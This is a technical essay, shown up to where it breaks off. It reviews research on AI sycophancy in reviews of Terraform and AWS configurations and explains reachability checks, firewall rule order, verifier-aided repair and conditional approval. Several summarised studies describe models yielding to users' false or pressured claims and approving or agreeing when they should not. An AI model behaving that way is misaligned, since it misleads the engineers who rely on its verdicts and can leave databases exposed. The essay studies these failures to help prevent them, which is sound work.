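A user's claim that a configuration is safe can be evidence that it is. In an invented example, half of a company's databases are internal, and engineers say "internal only" about 90% of the internal databases and 30% of the exposed ones. Out of 100 databases, they would make the claim about 45 internal and 15 exposed ones. A reviewer who hears the claim should raise the chance that a database is internal from 50% to 75% (45 out of 60), though the claim would still be wrong a quarter of the time. The claim deserves some weight as long as engineers are more likely to make it about an internal database than an exposed one.

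A user's claim can also show which answer they want. For example, "Please confirm it is fine to merge" makes it obvious that the user wants approval, but gives no information about the network.

Finally, a claim can narrow what a reviewer looks for. A reviewer who accepts "internal only" may stop checking who can connect, or may concentrate on the network and overlook missing backups. Firouzi's guided prompt contained no claim but had a similar effect, as both models found more of the problems it mentioned and fewer of some others. Narrowing is hard to detect in a single review, because an answer that omits a problem doesn't show whether the model considered it.

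In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tried to separate the effect of evidence from that of sycophancy. They gave four models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna.

The models changed their answers far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it was the user's own belief. When the researchers stated a source's past accuracy, the models followed sources with higher stated accuracy more often. The researchers also made a lookup tool return the wrong answer, and most models were nearly as likely to accept that answer when the user merely reported it as the tool's output as when the tool returned it directly.

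An engineer who writes "Security has signed off" is likewise passing on the verdict of a more credible source. If the pattern holds for infrastructure files, this claim will influence a review more than "I think this is fine", although the assistant can't check either claim from the file.

In another test, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, so on factual questions it seems to matter little whether the user will read the answer. Training on human approval could still have created this effect.

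### Asking and telling

The wording of a message matters even when its content stays the same, according to *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The researchers started with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds.

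They wrote each question in 11 ways, one as a question and ten as assertions. The assertions differed on three points:

- certainty: a plain statement, "I believe" or "I am convinced"
- perspective: "I believe" or "the user believes"
- direction: for the idea or against it

This factorial design combines several factors systematically, so researchers can estimate the effect of each one separately. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times. Two AI graders scored every answer from 0 to 3 on five traits, including excessive agreement, flattery and avoiding disagreement.

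Models showed almost no sycophancy when answering questions, but their sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher when they responded to assertions. Sycophancy also rose with the user's stated certainty. Most of that rise was between a plain statement and "I believe", with a small further rise for "I am convinced". Sycophancy was higher for claims phrased as "I believe" than for those phrased as "the user believes".

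The researchers then tried turning assertions into questions before the model answered. The table gives their statistical estimates of sycophancy, in units that have no everyday meaning. Lower numbers mean less sycophancy.

| What happened to the user's assertion | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The model answered it as written | 1.13 |
| The model answered with an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
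| The model rewrote it as a question, then answered | 0.16 |
| A separate model rewrote it as a question first | −0.55 |

Both kinds of rewriting worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the paper for general readers, therefore advises users to ask whether something is true instead of saying that they believe it.

For the orders database, the engineer could replace "Please confirm it is fine to merge" with "Is this safe to merge?". The claims about the network and the sign-off should be handled differently because they may contain information that the reviewer can't get from the file. If a system turned "security has signed off" into "Has security signed off?", the model couldn't answer. Keeping the statement, labeling it as unverified, and asking what else would have to be true for the file to be safe would be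 more useful.

The questions in the experiment had no correct answers, so the scores measure how agreeable the replies were and can't show whether the models made more mistakes. Part of the gap may also come from the grading, because a question takes no position and so gives a model little to agree with. A reviewer could praise an engineer's work and still reject the file, or approve a dangerous file in a neutral tone, so a study of false approvals would have to score the verdict separately from the tone.

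### Accepting corrections and resisting mistakes

Users are sometimes right when they disagree with an assistant. An engineer who points out that a flagged port serves a public website should be able to change the assistant's assessment.

*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) measures what Sinha calls correction selectivity, the ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting wrong ones. The benchmark has 600 multiple-choice questions from eight subject areas and applies three kinds of pressure, each in three wordings: doubt about the answer, an appeal to authority, and an explicit wrong suggestion. Sinha tested seven assistants and found large differences in how well they withstood pressure and in how selectively they changed their answers.

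An assistant that readily changes its answer may not be doing so for good reasons. For example, an assistant that accepts 95% of correct suggestions and 90% of wrong ones is very open to correction but barely distinguishes between the two. One that accepts 60% of correct suggestions and 10% of wrong ones ignores more good advice, but a change in its answer is much better evidence that the suggestion was correct.

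Shapira and colleagues found that resistance to users can have a downside. In a test that mixed correct and incorrect suggestions, Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the same suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Within a single model, instructions against sycophancy lowered adoption of suggestions from both the user and the trustworthy source, even though the instructions mentioned only the user.

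The researchers also studied open models, whose weights (internal numbers) anyone can inspect. Removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy made the models less sycophantic but also less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. An assistant that has learned to discount "internal only" might therefore also rely too little on a routing table that proves the claim.

### When the evidence is in front of the model

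When a model reviews a Terraform file, the file is in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to rely on memory. Two groups of researchers tested whether models stick to evidence in the prompt when a user disputes it.

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 fairly small open models on 770 claims from US government climate assessments. Experts had given each claim a confidence level from low to very high, and the models had to choose that level. They were tested with increasing amounts of supporting text, and with or without a user who insisted on a wrong level.

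The table shows how often three of the models chose the right level when the user said that other researchers disagreed with it.

| Text in the prompt | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 4.3% | 28.3% | 26.9% |
| Plus the evidence | 38.1% | 24.0% | 16.6% |
| Plus the gaps in the research | 35.8% | 19.4% | 11.7% |
| Plus the experts' reasons for their confidence | 58.6% | 49.6% | 47.3% |

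Evidence helped Mistral considerably, but Llama and Gemma did worse with it unless they also saw the experts' reasons. Those reasons often state the confidence level, so the last row partly measures whether a model will copy an answer it has been given when the user disagrees. The user's message also ended with "Please rate it accordingly", so some models may have followed that instruction without giving the user's claim much weight.

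The drop after the researchers added the gaps suggests a risk for infrastructure reviews, because Terraform files can also lack information. In the running example, a variable sets the subnets. An assistant that notes "the file doesn't show whether there is a gateway" might then accept the user's assurance in place of the missing information. However, climate assessments and Terraform files are very different texts, and the models in this study were far weaker than current commercial ones.

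*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning turned off. After the model answered a question, the user pushed a particular answer three times. The researchers counted how often the model had adopted that answer by the end.

Whether models accepted a user's claim depended most on how hard it was to check. They adopted wrong answers to simple factual questions in only 1.3% of conversations. For logic puzzles, the researchers calculated the smallest number of clues needed to disprove the user's answer. Models accepted the wrong answer 6.4% of the time when one clue was enough, and 48% of the time when it took 12 or 16.

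Most of these concessions came from models that couldn't solve the puzzle. On the harder puzzles, models gave in 3.5% of the time when they could reliably find the answer and 35.5% of the time when they couldn't. When the researchers retested Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with maximum reasoning, the two models solved nearly all of the harder puzzles and never gave in on the reasoning questions.

Claims about the orders database also differ in how hard they are to check. If the engineer says the firewall admits only the company's network, the line containing 0.0.0.0/0 disproves it. If the engineer says the subnets are private, a reviewer has to trace a variable to the code that creates the subnets, then find their routing table and look for a gateway. Extra reasoning could help an assistant do this if those files are in the prompt, but it can't help the assistant confirm a sign-off it has no record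 of.

Appeals to authority were among the most damaging kinds of pressure for many of the models in Koneru's study, but in Yang's experiment they had no more effect than repeating the wrong answer. Yang's models were newer and had already answered once before the user objected. An engineer who claims that a configuration is safe usually does so in the same message that submits the file for review, before the assistant has given a verdict.

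### Claims about code

Research on application code comes closer to infrastructure review. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) tested how well models detect code smells, which are patterns that suggest code will be hard to maintain. Most code smells have nothing to do with security. Misleading statements in the prompt changed up to 72% of a model's verdicts on unchanged code, and in the worst cases, models agreed with the misleading statement more than 90% of the time.

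*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence for security flaws. In tests of six models, the way information about code was presented systematically affected their judgments of whether the code was vulnerable.

### Leniency and discrimination

If a model flags fewer unsafe files after a user says they are safe, it may have become less likely to flag files in general, or it may have become worse at distinguishing safe files from unsafe ones. The two changes look identical in a test that contains only unsafe files.

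The table uses invented numbers for a model that reviews 100 safe and 100 unsafe files. The first row shows its verdicts when the user makes no claim, and the other rows show two ways a claim could change them.

| Reviewer | Unsafe files rejected | Safe files rejected | Correct verdicts out of 200 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | 80 | 20 | 160 | 1.68 |
| Claim makes it more lenient | 60 | 8 | 152 | 1.66 |
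| Claim makes it worse at telling files apart | 60 | 40 | 120 | 0.51 |

In both cases, false approvals double from 20 to 40. The lenient reviewer partly makes up for this by rejecting only 8 safe files instead of 20. The other reviewer also rejects more safe files than before.

The last column gives a standard measure of discrimination from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals:

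d′ = z(share of unsafe files rejected) − z(share of safe files rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. Without a claim, d′ is therefore 0.84 + 0.84, or 1.68. A reviewer that guesses at random has a d′ of 0. The lenient reviewer's d′ barely changes, because the reviewer can still tell the files apart almost as well as before and only needs more evidence before it objects.

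The difference affects how a company could fix the problem. Telling the lenient reviewer to be stricter could bring it back to rejecting about 80 unsafe files and 20 safe ones. If the other reviewer became strict enough to catch 80 unsafe files again, it would also reject about 63 of the safe ones. For that reviewer, the company would need to provide better information, such as the routing table, or leave the user's claim out of the review.

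Models differ widely in how many correct files they reject. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmud in which 12 current models reviewed matching correct and faulty modules in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, yet the share of correct modules rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. A test with only faulty modules would have made nearly all of these models look excellent.

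Stricter or longer instructions can also make reviews worse. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct code and accepted faulty code, and that more elaborate prompts could make them criticise correct code even more.

### How far the results apply to infrastructure files

The studies of infrastructure files didn't test claims, and the studies of claims didn't use infrastructure files.

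| Study | What the models judged | Did a user make a claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and colleagues | Ansible and Puppet files | No |
| Mei and Fu | Puppet, Ansible and Chef files | No |
| Bin Bari | Terraform files | No |
| Dubois and colleagues | Debatable questions about everyday life and health | Yes |
| Sinha | Multiple-choice questions | Yes |
| Shapira and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions | Yes |
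| Koneru and colleagues | Climate claims with supporting text | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Facts, puzzles and open questions | Yes |

Users' claims probably affect infrastructure reviews too, because the effect appears in different kinds of material, including application code. The size of the effect is unknown. It could be smaller than in these studies, since a line such as `publicly_accessible = true` is easy to check, or larger, since many claims about infrastructure concern networks and approvals that the file doesn't describe.

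The studies also tested false claims far more often than true ones, although many engineers who call a system "internal only" are right. An assistant could do well in most of these tests by ignoring users' claims, but it would be a poor reviewer.

### The missing experiment

To measure the effect directly, researchers would need to combine true and false claims with safe and unsafe configurations. For example, they could have the user always say, "This network has no connection to the internet," and write four versions of the orders database, one for each combination, each with a routing table that shows whether the claim is true.

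| | Safe configuration | Unsafe configuration |
|---|---|---|
| **True claim:** no internet gateway | The firewall admits only the company's own address range | The firewall is equally narrow, but an access role in the file can read every storage bucket in the account |
| **False claim:** the subnets have a gateway | The database has a private address, and the firewall admits only the application's servers | The database has a public address, and the firewall admits 0.0.0.0/0 |

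Each combination would reveal a different mistake. When the claim is true but the file is unsafe, the closed network does not limit the role's permissions, so a model that approves the file only after hearing the claim has probably checked for fewer problems because of it. When the claim is false but the file is safe, a good reviewer would correct the user and still approve the file. A model that rejected it would be treating the engineer's wrong statement as a fault in the configuration.

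The model should review every file with the claim, and several times without it, because its verdict can change by chance. A third condition could add an irrelevant sentence of the same length, to check that the effect comes from the claim and not from the extra text.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) sets out two requirements that a test of configuration review could use. Pressure independence means that the answer stays the same when only the user's pressure changes. Evidence responsiveness means that the answer changes when the evidence does. A test of evidence responsiveness could include pairs of files that both open port 5432 to 0.0.0.0/0 and differ only in whether the subnets have a route to an internet gateway. The model's verdict should depend on the routing table, whatever the user says.

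Pressure independence is a fair standard only when the files show whether the configuration is safe. The researchers should therefore repeat the experiment without the routing table. The model would then be unable to tell a true claim from a false one, so it couldn't be expected to respond to them differently. The best answer would often be to ask a question or approve the configuration conditionally, and the scoring would have to allow for both. Ways to check the user's claim would matter most in this version.

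*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for general questions with a similar structure. The researchers ask each question in six ways: with no additions, with correct or incorrect pressure from a user, with supporting or conflicting background text, and with an incorrect user and conflicting text together. In the last version, the user and the text support different answers, so the researchers can tell which one the model followed. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, followed the text 44.0% of the time and the user 22.5% of the time. A Terraform version of the benchmark could replace the background text with a routing table.

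The experiment would need a fairly large number of files. If a model wrongly approves 20 of 100 unsafe files, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. With 400 files, it is about 4 points. Reviewing the same files with and without the claim would make the comparison more precise, because the researchers could see which verdicts changed. They should also record whether the model named the real weakness, since a model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, such as rejecting an open database only because it lacks a cost label.

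## Checking whether a stated assumption is true

A reviewer often can't tell from a Terraform file whether a user's claim about it is true, but may be able to find out elsewhere. If the claim is about the future, such as that the configuration is temporary, there is no evidence to check yet.

| Claim | Where the evidence is | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| "Internal only" | The files that define the network, and the live cloud account | Whether internet traffic can reach the database |
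| "Security has signed off" | The organisation's records | Whether the approval covers this exact change |
| "No real data" | The live database and whatever fills it | Where the rows come from |
| "Temporary" | Nowhere yet | Whether something will end the exposure on a fixed date |

### Sign-offs, data and end dates

If the security team recorded its approval, the assistant can ask for a link to the record. The reviewer then compares the record with the Terraform plan. If the team permitted port 5432 from the office network and the plan opens it to 0.0.0.0/0, the approval is real but doesn't cover this change. The comparison is easiest when the record includes a commit identifier, the code that version-control software gives each saved version of the files. The reviewer can then list every line that has changed since the approval.

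A Terraform file can disprove a user's claim that a database holds "no real data", but it can't prove it. If the file sets `snapshot_identifier`, RDS fills the new database from a saved copy of another one, and if that copy came from production, the claim is false from the start. Without that setting, the database starts empty and an application or import job fills it later, so somebody has to examine the live database or the job. Asking the owner of the import job is better than letting the assistant read the tables, which would expose any customer records in them to the assistant.

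A reviewer can't verify today that an engineer will delete a database on Friday, but can ask for a scheduled job that runs `terraform destroy` and check that the job would work. In the running example, the job would stop with an error and leave the database open, because Terraform by default requires a final snapshot when it deletes an RDS database, and the file doesn't give that snapshot a name. Adding `final_snapshot_identifier = "orders-final"` fixes this. The setting `deletion_protection = true` would also block the job.

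### Four conditions for a connection from the internet

"Internal only" is too vague to check. One checkable version is that no machine on the internet can connect directly to port 5432 on the orders database.

AWS's *Configuration for internet access* lists what a machine in a VPC needs in order to receive traffic from the internet. Applied to the database, the list gives four conditions:

reachable = public address AND route to an internet gateway AND access list admits the port AND security group admits the port

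A route table lists where traffic for each range of addresses goes next. An access list, which AWS calls a network ACL, is a firewall for a whole subnet, while a security group protects individual resources. The connection fails if any one of the conditions is false.

The running example gives the public address and the security group. The other two values below are invented.

| Condition | Value | Met? |
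|---|---|---|
| Public address | `publicly_accessible = true` | Yes |
| Route to an internet gateway | The subnets' route table sends 0.0.0.0/0 to an internet gateway | Yes |
| Access list | Allows all traffic | Yes |
| Security group | Allows port 5432 from 0.0.0.0/0 | Yes |

With these values, strangers can connect and the engineer's claim is false. The invented route is common because AWS supplies every default VPC with an internet gateway and a route to it. An engineer who used the default VPC would have both without configuring them.

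Suppose the route comes from this block:

```hcl
resource "aws_route" "outbound" {
  route_table_id         = aws_route_table.orders.id
  destination_cidr_block = "0.0.0.0/0"
  gateway_id             = aws_internet_gateway.main.id
}
```

If the engineer replaces the last setting with `nat_gateway_id = aws_nat_gateway.main.id`, the claim becomes true, even though the other three conditions still hold and a scanner would still report the public address. A NAT gateway lets machines in the subnet start connections to the internet but doesn't let machines on the internet start connections to them.

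Removing the route to the internet gateway keeps the database private only if it is done for every subnet in the database's subnet group, because RDS chooses among them and may move the database when a standby copy takes over. The database's privacy also then depends on a route table that another team may own. If a colleague later restores the route for an unrelated server in the same subnet, the database becomes reachable again, although nobody has edited its file. AWS also warns that making a public database's subnet private can affect the database's availability. Setting `publicly_accessible = false` is more dependable because the setting is in the database's own file.

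A reviewer who sees only the security group can't tell the two versions apart, because its rule is the same in both. If the rule admitted only 10.0.0.0/16 instead, one of the four conditions would be false and the reviewer wouldn't need to check the other three. The reviewer would still need to see the database's `vpc_security_group_ids`, because AWS combines the rules of every attached group and another group might open the port.

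The engineer's own test can also mislead. The name of a public RDS database resolves to its private address from inside the VPC and to its public address from outside. An engineer who looks up the name from a server in the VPC might see 10.0.3.17 and wrongly conclude that the database is internal.

Even when a service really is "internal only", that rules out only direct connections from outside. In the Capital One breach, a server forwarded an outsider's request to a service that accepted requests only from that server.

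### The order of firewall rules

The condition on the access list can be the hardest to read, because the order of the rules affects the result. According to AWS's *Network ACL rules*, AWS starts with the lowest-numbered rule and applies the first one that matches, even if a later rule contradicts it. Suppose the database's subnet has this list for incoming traffic:

| Rule | Action | Port | Source |
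|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Allow | 5432 | 10.0.0.0/16 |
| 110 | Allow | All | 0.0.0.0/0 |
| 120 | Deny | 5432 | 0.0.0.0/0 |
| * | Deny | All | 0.0.0.0/0 |

A stranger at 203.0.113.7 tries to connect to port 5432. Rule 100 doesn't match, because the address is outside its range. Rule 110 matches all traffic, so the access list admits the connection and AWS never evaluates rule 120. A reviewer who searched the list for a rule denying port 5432 would find one and could wrongly conclude that the port is closed.

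Renumbering rule 120 as 105 fixes the list. Traffic from inside the VPC still matches rule 100, outside traffic to port 5432 now matches the deny rule, and all other traffic reaches rule 110. A rule's number, not its position in the Terraform file, determines when it is evaluated.

Access lists also check replies separately from requests. AWS's *Custom network ACL* includes an outbound rule for ports 32768 to 65535 so that responses can return to clients. If the database's subnet lacked such a rule, strangers couldn't complete a connection even with port 5432 open.

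Other AWS rules don't depend on order. Security groups contain only allow rules, so no rule can cancel another. In an access policy, a matching deny overrides every allow, wherever the deny appears. An access policy would therefore enforce a deny equivalent to the one in rule 120, which has no effect in the access list.

Overlapping rules are common in real networks. *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 37.7% of 11,088 access lists from a university campus contained rules that matched some of the same traffic but took opposite actions. Many such pairs are deliberate, such as a rule that allows one machine followed by a rule that denies everyone else. The share fell to about 18.6% when the researchers excluded pairs in which one rule's traffic lies entirely within the other's. That stricter count would also exclude the faulty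 pair in the table above, because rule 110 matches all the traffic that rule 120 does. Neither figure therefore measures how many lists contain mistakes.

An assistant that adds a rule to such a list has to decide where to put it, and the request may not make the position clear. The researchers' prototype, Clarify, asks the user. A model first writes the new rule separately from the list, along with a formal description of what the rule should do. The user checks the description, and the network verifier Batfish checks the rule against it. Clarify then finds an input whose result differs between two possible positions and asks the user which result is right.

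Each answer can rule out half of the remaining positions. If the new rule overlaps with 15 existing ones, there are 16 meaningful positions, so four questions are enough. So far, the prototype can place a rule only at the top or bottom of the list. In a small test on three simulated routers, GPT-4 wrote every piece correctly the first time, but the user still had to answer 17 questions about placement. A more capable model wouldn't remove the need for those questions, because the missing information was about what the user wanted.

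### Tools that compute reachability and access

People can trace four conditions by hand for one database, but a company may have thousands of resources and several connected networks. Programs can work out the answer from the configuration without sending any traffic.

| Tool | Input | Result | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batfish | Configuration files of routers and firewalls | Whether traffic can get from one point to another, or an example that breaks a requirement | Incomplete coverage of protocols; its model can differ from real devices |
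| AWS Reachability Analyzer | A source, a destination, a port and a protocol | The path step by step, or a component that blocks it | IPv4 only; both ends in one AWS Region |
| AWS Network Access Analyzer | A description of the paths to look for | Examples of matching paths | IPv4 only; one account and Region; ignores network firewall rules |

Batfish calculates the routes each device would learn and then works out where each device would send a packet. It needs only files, so engineers can use it before they change anything.

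Reachability Analyzer builds its model from a live AWS account. To check the orders database, an engineer would choose the internet gateway as the source, TCP as the protocol and 5432 as the port. AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* doesn't list RDS databases among the possible destinations, so the engineer would select the database's network interface instead. If the tool finds a blocking component, removing it won't necessarily open the path, because there may be others behind it. In 2025, AWS added the option to exclude a component, for example to find any route that avoids the company's firewall (*Amazon VPC Reachability Analyzer now supports resource exclusion*).

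Network Access Analyzer suits broader claims, such as "nothing in this account is open to the internet". The user describes the forbidden network paths, and the tool looks for matches. AWS's *How Network Access Analyzer works* (2026) warns that some findings may be false, because the tool ignores the rules of some firewalls that could block the traffic. The tool also returns only some of the matching paths, so fixing every path it lists may leave others open.

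The two AWS tools analyse only IPv4, so they would miss the internet-accessible IPv6 endpoint that RDS gives a public database with both IPv4 and IPv6 addresses. The running example's security group has no IPv6 range, so its database can't be reached from the internet over IPv6.

Both AWS tools also need the resource to exist. If an engineer runs one only after creating the orders database, strangers may have had a chance to connect before the check. But the subnets usually exist before the database does, so a reviewer can read their route tables first.

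Access analysers do similar work for permissions. An AWS policy allows a request if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does. An analyser translates this rule into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) describes several such analysers, including one by D'Antoni and colleagues that checks whether a policy is public.

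A solver can also compare two policies. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a model that should let developers read project files but grants access to `project-*` instead of `project-data/*`. A solver could find a request that only the broader policy allows, such as one for `project-payroll/salaries.csv`. Someone still has to specify the narrower policy, because the solver can't determine which files the company meant.

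An assistant can use these tools too. AWS's *Overview of Amazon Q network reachability analysis* describes a previewed feature of the assistant Amazon Q that uses Reachability Analyzer to answer plain-English questions about connectivity. An assistant with that access could test the engineer's claim that a resource is "internal only" instead of relying on it.

### Models that write rules with a verifier's help

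Researchers have paired models with verifiers since at least 2023, when *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* described turning Batfish's error messages into correction requests for a model. The newer experiments cover routers, firewalls and AWS access policies. None uses Terraform files or includes a user who claims a configuration is safe.

Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, first measured how well models repair networks without a verifier's help. Their benchmark, Cornetto, has 231 broken networks with 20 to 754 routers each. For each network, the model received the configuration files and a list of the requirements the network no longer met, such as "router A can reach this range of addresses". The model had one attempt at the repair, which Batfish then checked.

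The researchers score each repair on what it fixes and what it breaks:

fix score = fixed ÷ (fixed + still broken + newly broken)

regression rate = newly broken ÷ (fixed + still broken + newly broken)

If a fault breaks 100 requirements and a model restores 60 but breaks 10 others, the fix score is 60 ÷ 110, or 55%, and the regression rate is 9%.

GPT-5.2 had the highest fix score of the nine models, 57.8%, but it fully repaired only 25.5% of the networks and had a regression rate of 8.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a lower fix score (44.2%), but it also broke less (3.5%) and fully repaired almost as many networks (24.3%). Partial repairs can be hard to spot by reading the files, because the faults changed less than 1% of the lines on average but broke up to half of the requirements.

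In a follow-up, Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, let models work in steps on the same 231 networks. An agent could open files, edit them and, in some versions, run the verifier before submitting. These are the results for GPT-5 mini:

| Setup | Fix score | Regression rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.9% | 13.3% | $0.018 |
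| Agent without the verifier, 30 steps | 45.2% | 4.4% | $0.091 |
| Agent with the verifier, 20 steps | 42.7% | 0.9% | $0.050 |
| Agent with the verifier, 30 steps | 40.8% | 1.3% | $0.049 |

With 30 steps, access to the verifier cut new faults by more than two thirds but also lowered the fix score. The researchers suggest that the feedback made the model more cautious. Checking also took steps that the agent could have used for repairs. When the agent had the verifier and also received all the files at the start, so it didn't need steps to fetch them, its fix score rose to 49.1% with the same 1.3% regression rate. This suggests that the step limit explains at least part of the drop. For the smaller model Qwen3.5-9B, the verifier improved both measures slightly.

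Realistic feedback can also come from an emulator, which runs the router software on virtual machines. In *NetConfArena*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave agents 480 configuration tasks on small emulated networks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 85.2% of them, but only 73.8% with extended reasoning turned on, partly because it then sometimes submitted early after an error message. The success rate was much higher than in Cornetto, but the networks were far smaller and the agents could test their work.

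One failure that Liu and colleagues describe resembles a false assumption about the surroundings. An agent replaced the addresses in the task with its own scheme. The result was internally consistent but suited a different network. A reviewer who read only the agent's files might have found nothing wrong.

For firewalls, Taghiyev and Aslanbayli (2025), in *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration*, had models translate plain-English requests into a structured form, which an ordinary program then turned into firewall commands. About 85% of their handwritten tests passed. Their system blocks any rule that allows traffic from every source to every destination, but it would probably not block the running example, which allows any source to reach a single database. The system also runs Batfish, but only to check syntax and find references to missing objects. It doesn't check which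 sources can reach which destinations, so "verified with Batfish" can describe a much weaker check than the one in Cornetto.

A valid access rule can fail in the same way. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model given a single attempt got the deny rules wrong in 62.5% of the policies that needed them. Some of its files set the default to "not allowed" but had no active rule prohibiting the action in question. Compiling the policies doesn't reveal this kind of error.

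*CloudFix* (Hall, Ungaro and Eiers, 2025) used an SMT solver to check a model's repairs to 282 faulty AWS policies from a public help forum. Each policy came with a list of requests that it should allow or deny, and the model had up to five attempts. In one version, the researchers also used the solver to find the statement that caused each error and told the model which one it was.

| Requests to satisfy | Fully repaired without the faulty statements identified | Fully repaired with them identified |
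|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.2% | 84.0% |
| 30 | 22.3% | 54.3% |
| 50 | 0% | 2.5% |

Specific feedback helped a great deal until the lists of requests became long. The model, CodeLlama-7B, is small and old, so a current one would probably handle more requests. Some of its failed repairs dropped a condition that restricted access to certain IP addresses. The solver could catch this only if a request on the list depended on that condition, so a policy that passes all ten checks may still wrongly allow a request that isn't on the list.

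### Conditional approval

When the reviewer can't confirm a claim immediately, the choice isn't limited to trusting the engineer and rejecting the file. The reviewer can approve the file on a stated condition, "if A then P", where A is an assumption about the surroundings and P is the safety property that matters. For the orders database, these could be:

- **A:** No subnet in the database's subnet group has a route to an internet gateway.
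- **P:** No machine on the internet can connect directly to port 5432 on the database.

The reviewer can verify that the database is safe from direct connections if the user's assumption is true, without knowing whether it is true. A direct connection requires all four conditions, and the assumption rules one of them out, so the other three don't matter. To establish that the database is in fact safe from direct connections, somebody with access to the account has to confirm the assumption.

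Writing out the condition also shows which claims are relevant. Neither "security has signed off" nor "no real data" implies P, although the second could support a different property, such as "an intruder can't obtain customer records". "Temporary" supports only a limit on how long the exposure lasts.

A proof of "if A then P" can still mislead. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, identifies eight ways this can happen, and several apply to infrastructure. The property may hold only because its condition is never met. For example, the orders database satisfies "every database tagged production has a private address" because it has no tag. The assumption may also hide a fault in the file. "If the firewall admits only our network, strangers can't connect" is true, but the file opens the port to 0.0.0.0/0. An assumption should describe the file's surroundings, and the reviewer should check the file itself.

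The formal version may also differ from what the engineer meant. "Internal" could mean the VPC or the whole company, including suppliers who use its private network. No program can determine which the engineer meant. Shashank's method has two people or models write the formal version independently. If the versions disagree, the user gets a concrete example to judge, such as whether a supplier on the private network should be able to connect.

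Shashank tested the method on hardware designs and application code, not infrastructure. In ten coding tasks, three models wrote both the code and its tests. The code violated the requests 33 times. All 33 violations passed the models' own tests, while Shashank's method wrongly certified three of them. An assistant that writes a configuration should therefore not be the only one to write the condition for approving it.

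An engineer may read "approved" and overlook the condition. For the orders database, Terraform can enforce it:

```hcl
data "aws_db_subnet_group" "orders" {
  name = var.db_subnet_group
}

data "aws_route_table" "db" {
  for_each  = toset(data.aws_db_subnet_group.orders.subnet_ids)
  subnet_id = each.value
}

resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  # other settings omitted
  lifecycle {
    precondition {
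      condition = alltrue(flatten([
        for table in data.aws_route_table.db : [
          for route in table.routes : !startswith(route.gateway_id, "igw-")
        ]
      ]))
      error_message = "A database subnet has a route to an internet gateway."
    }
  }
}
```

The `data` blocks look up the database's subnets and their route tables. The `precondition` checks that no route leads to an internet gateway, whose identifier starts with `igw-`. If one does, Terraform stops before it creates the database.

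This check runs only when somebody runs Terraform, and a colleague could add a gateway route the next day. Taghiyev and Aslanbayli likewise argue that, because networks change, firewall safeguards hold only if somebody repeats the checks. AWS's *rds-instance-subnet-igw-check* can periodically check a live account and report any RDS database in a subnet with a route to an internet gateway.

The approval also needs a record, so that people can tell later whether it still applies:

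| Field | Entry for the orders database |
|---|---|
| Change | Commit 4f2a91c |
| Assumption | No database subnet has a route to an internet gateway |
| Property | No machine on the internet can connect directly to port 5432 |
| Who must confirm the assumption | The network team |
| Evidence | The route table of every subnet in the group, with the date |
| Expires | January 15, 2027, or earlier if the file or a route table changes |
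| On expiry | Confirm the assumption again, or make the database private |

If the evidence is a result from Reachability Analyzer, the team should save a copy, because AWS deletes each analysis after 120 days.

A condition is worth this effort only if the engineer has a reason to keep the unsafe setting. Otherwise, changing the file is cheaper than confirming and monitoring the assumption. The assistant's reply to the engineer could therefore offer the change first:

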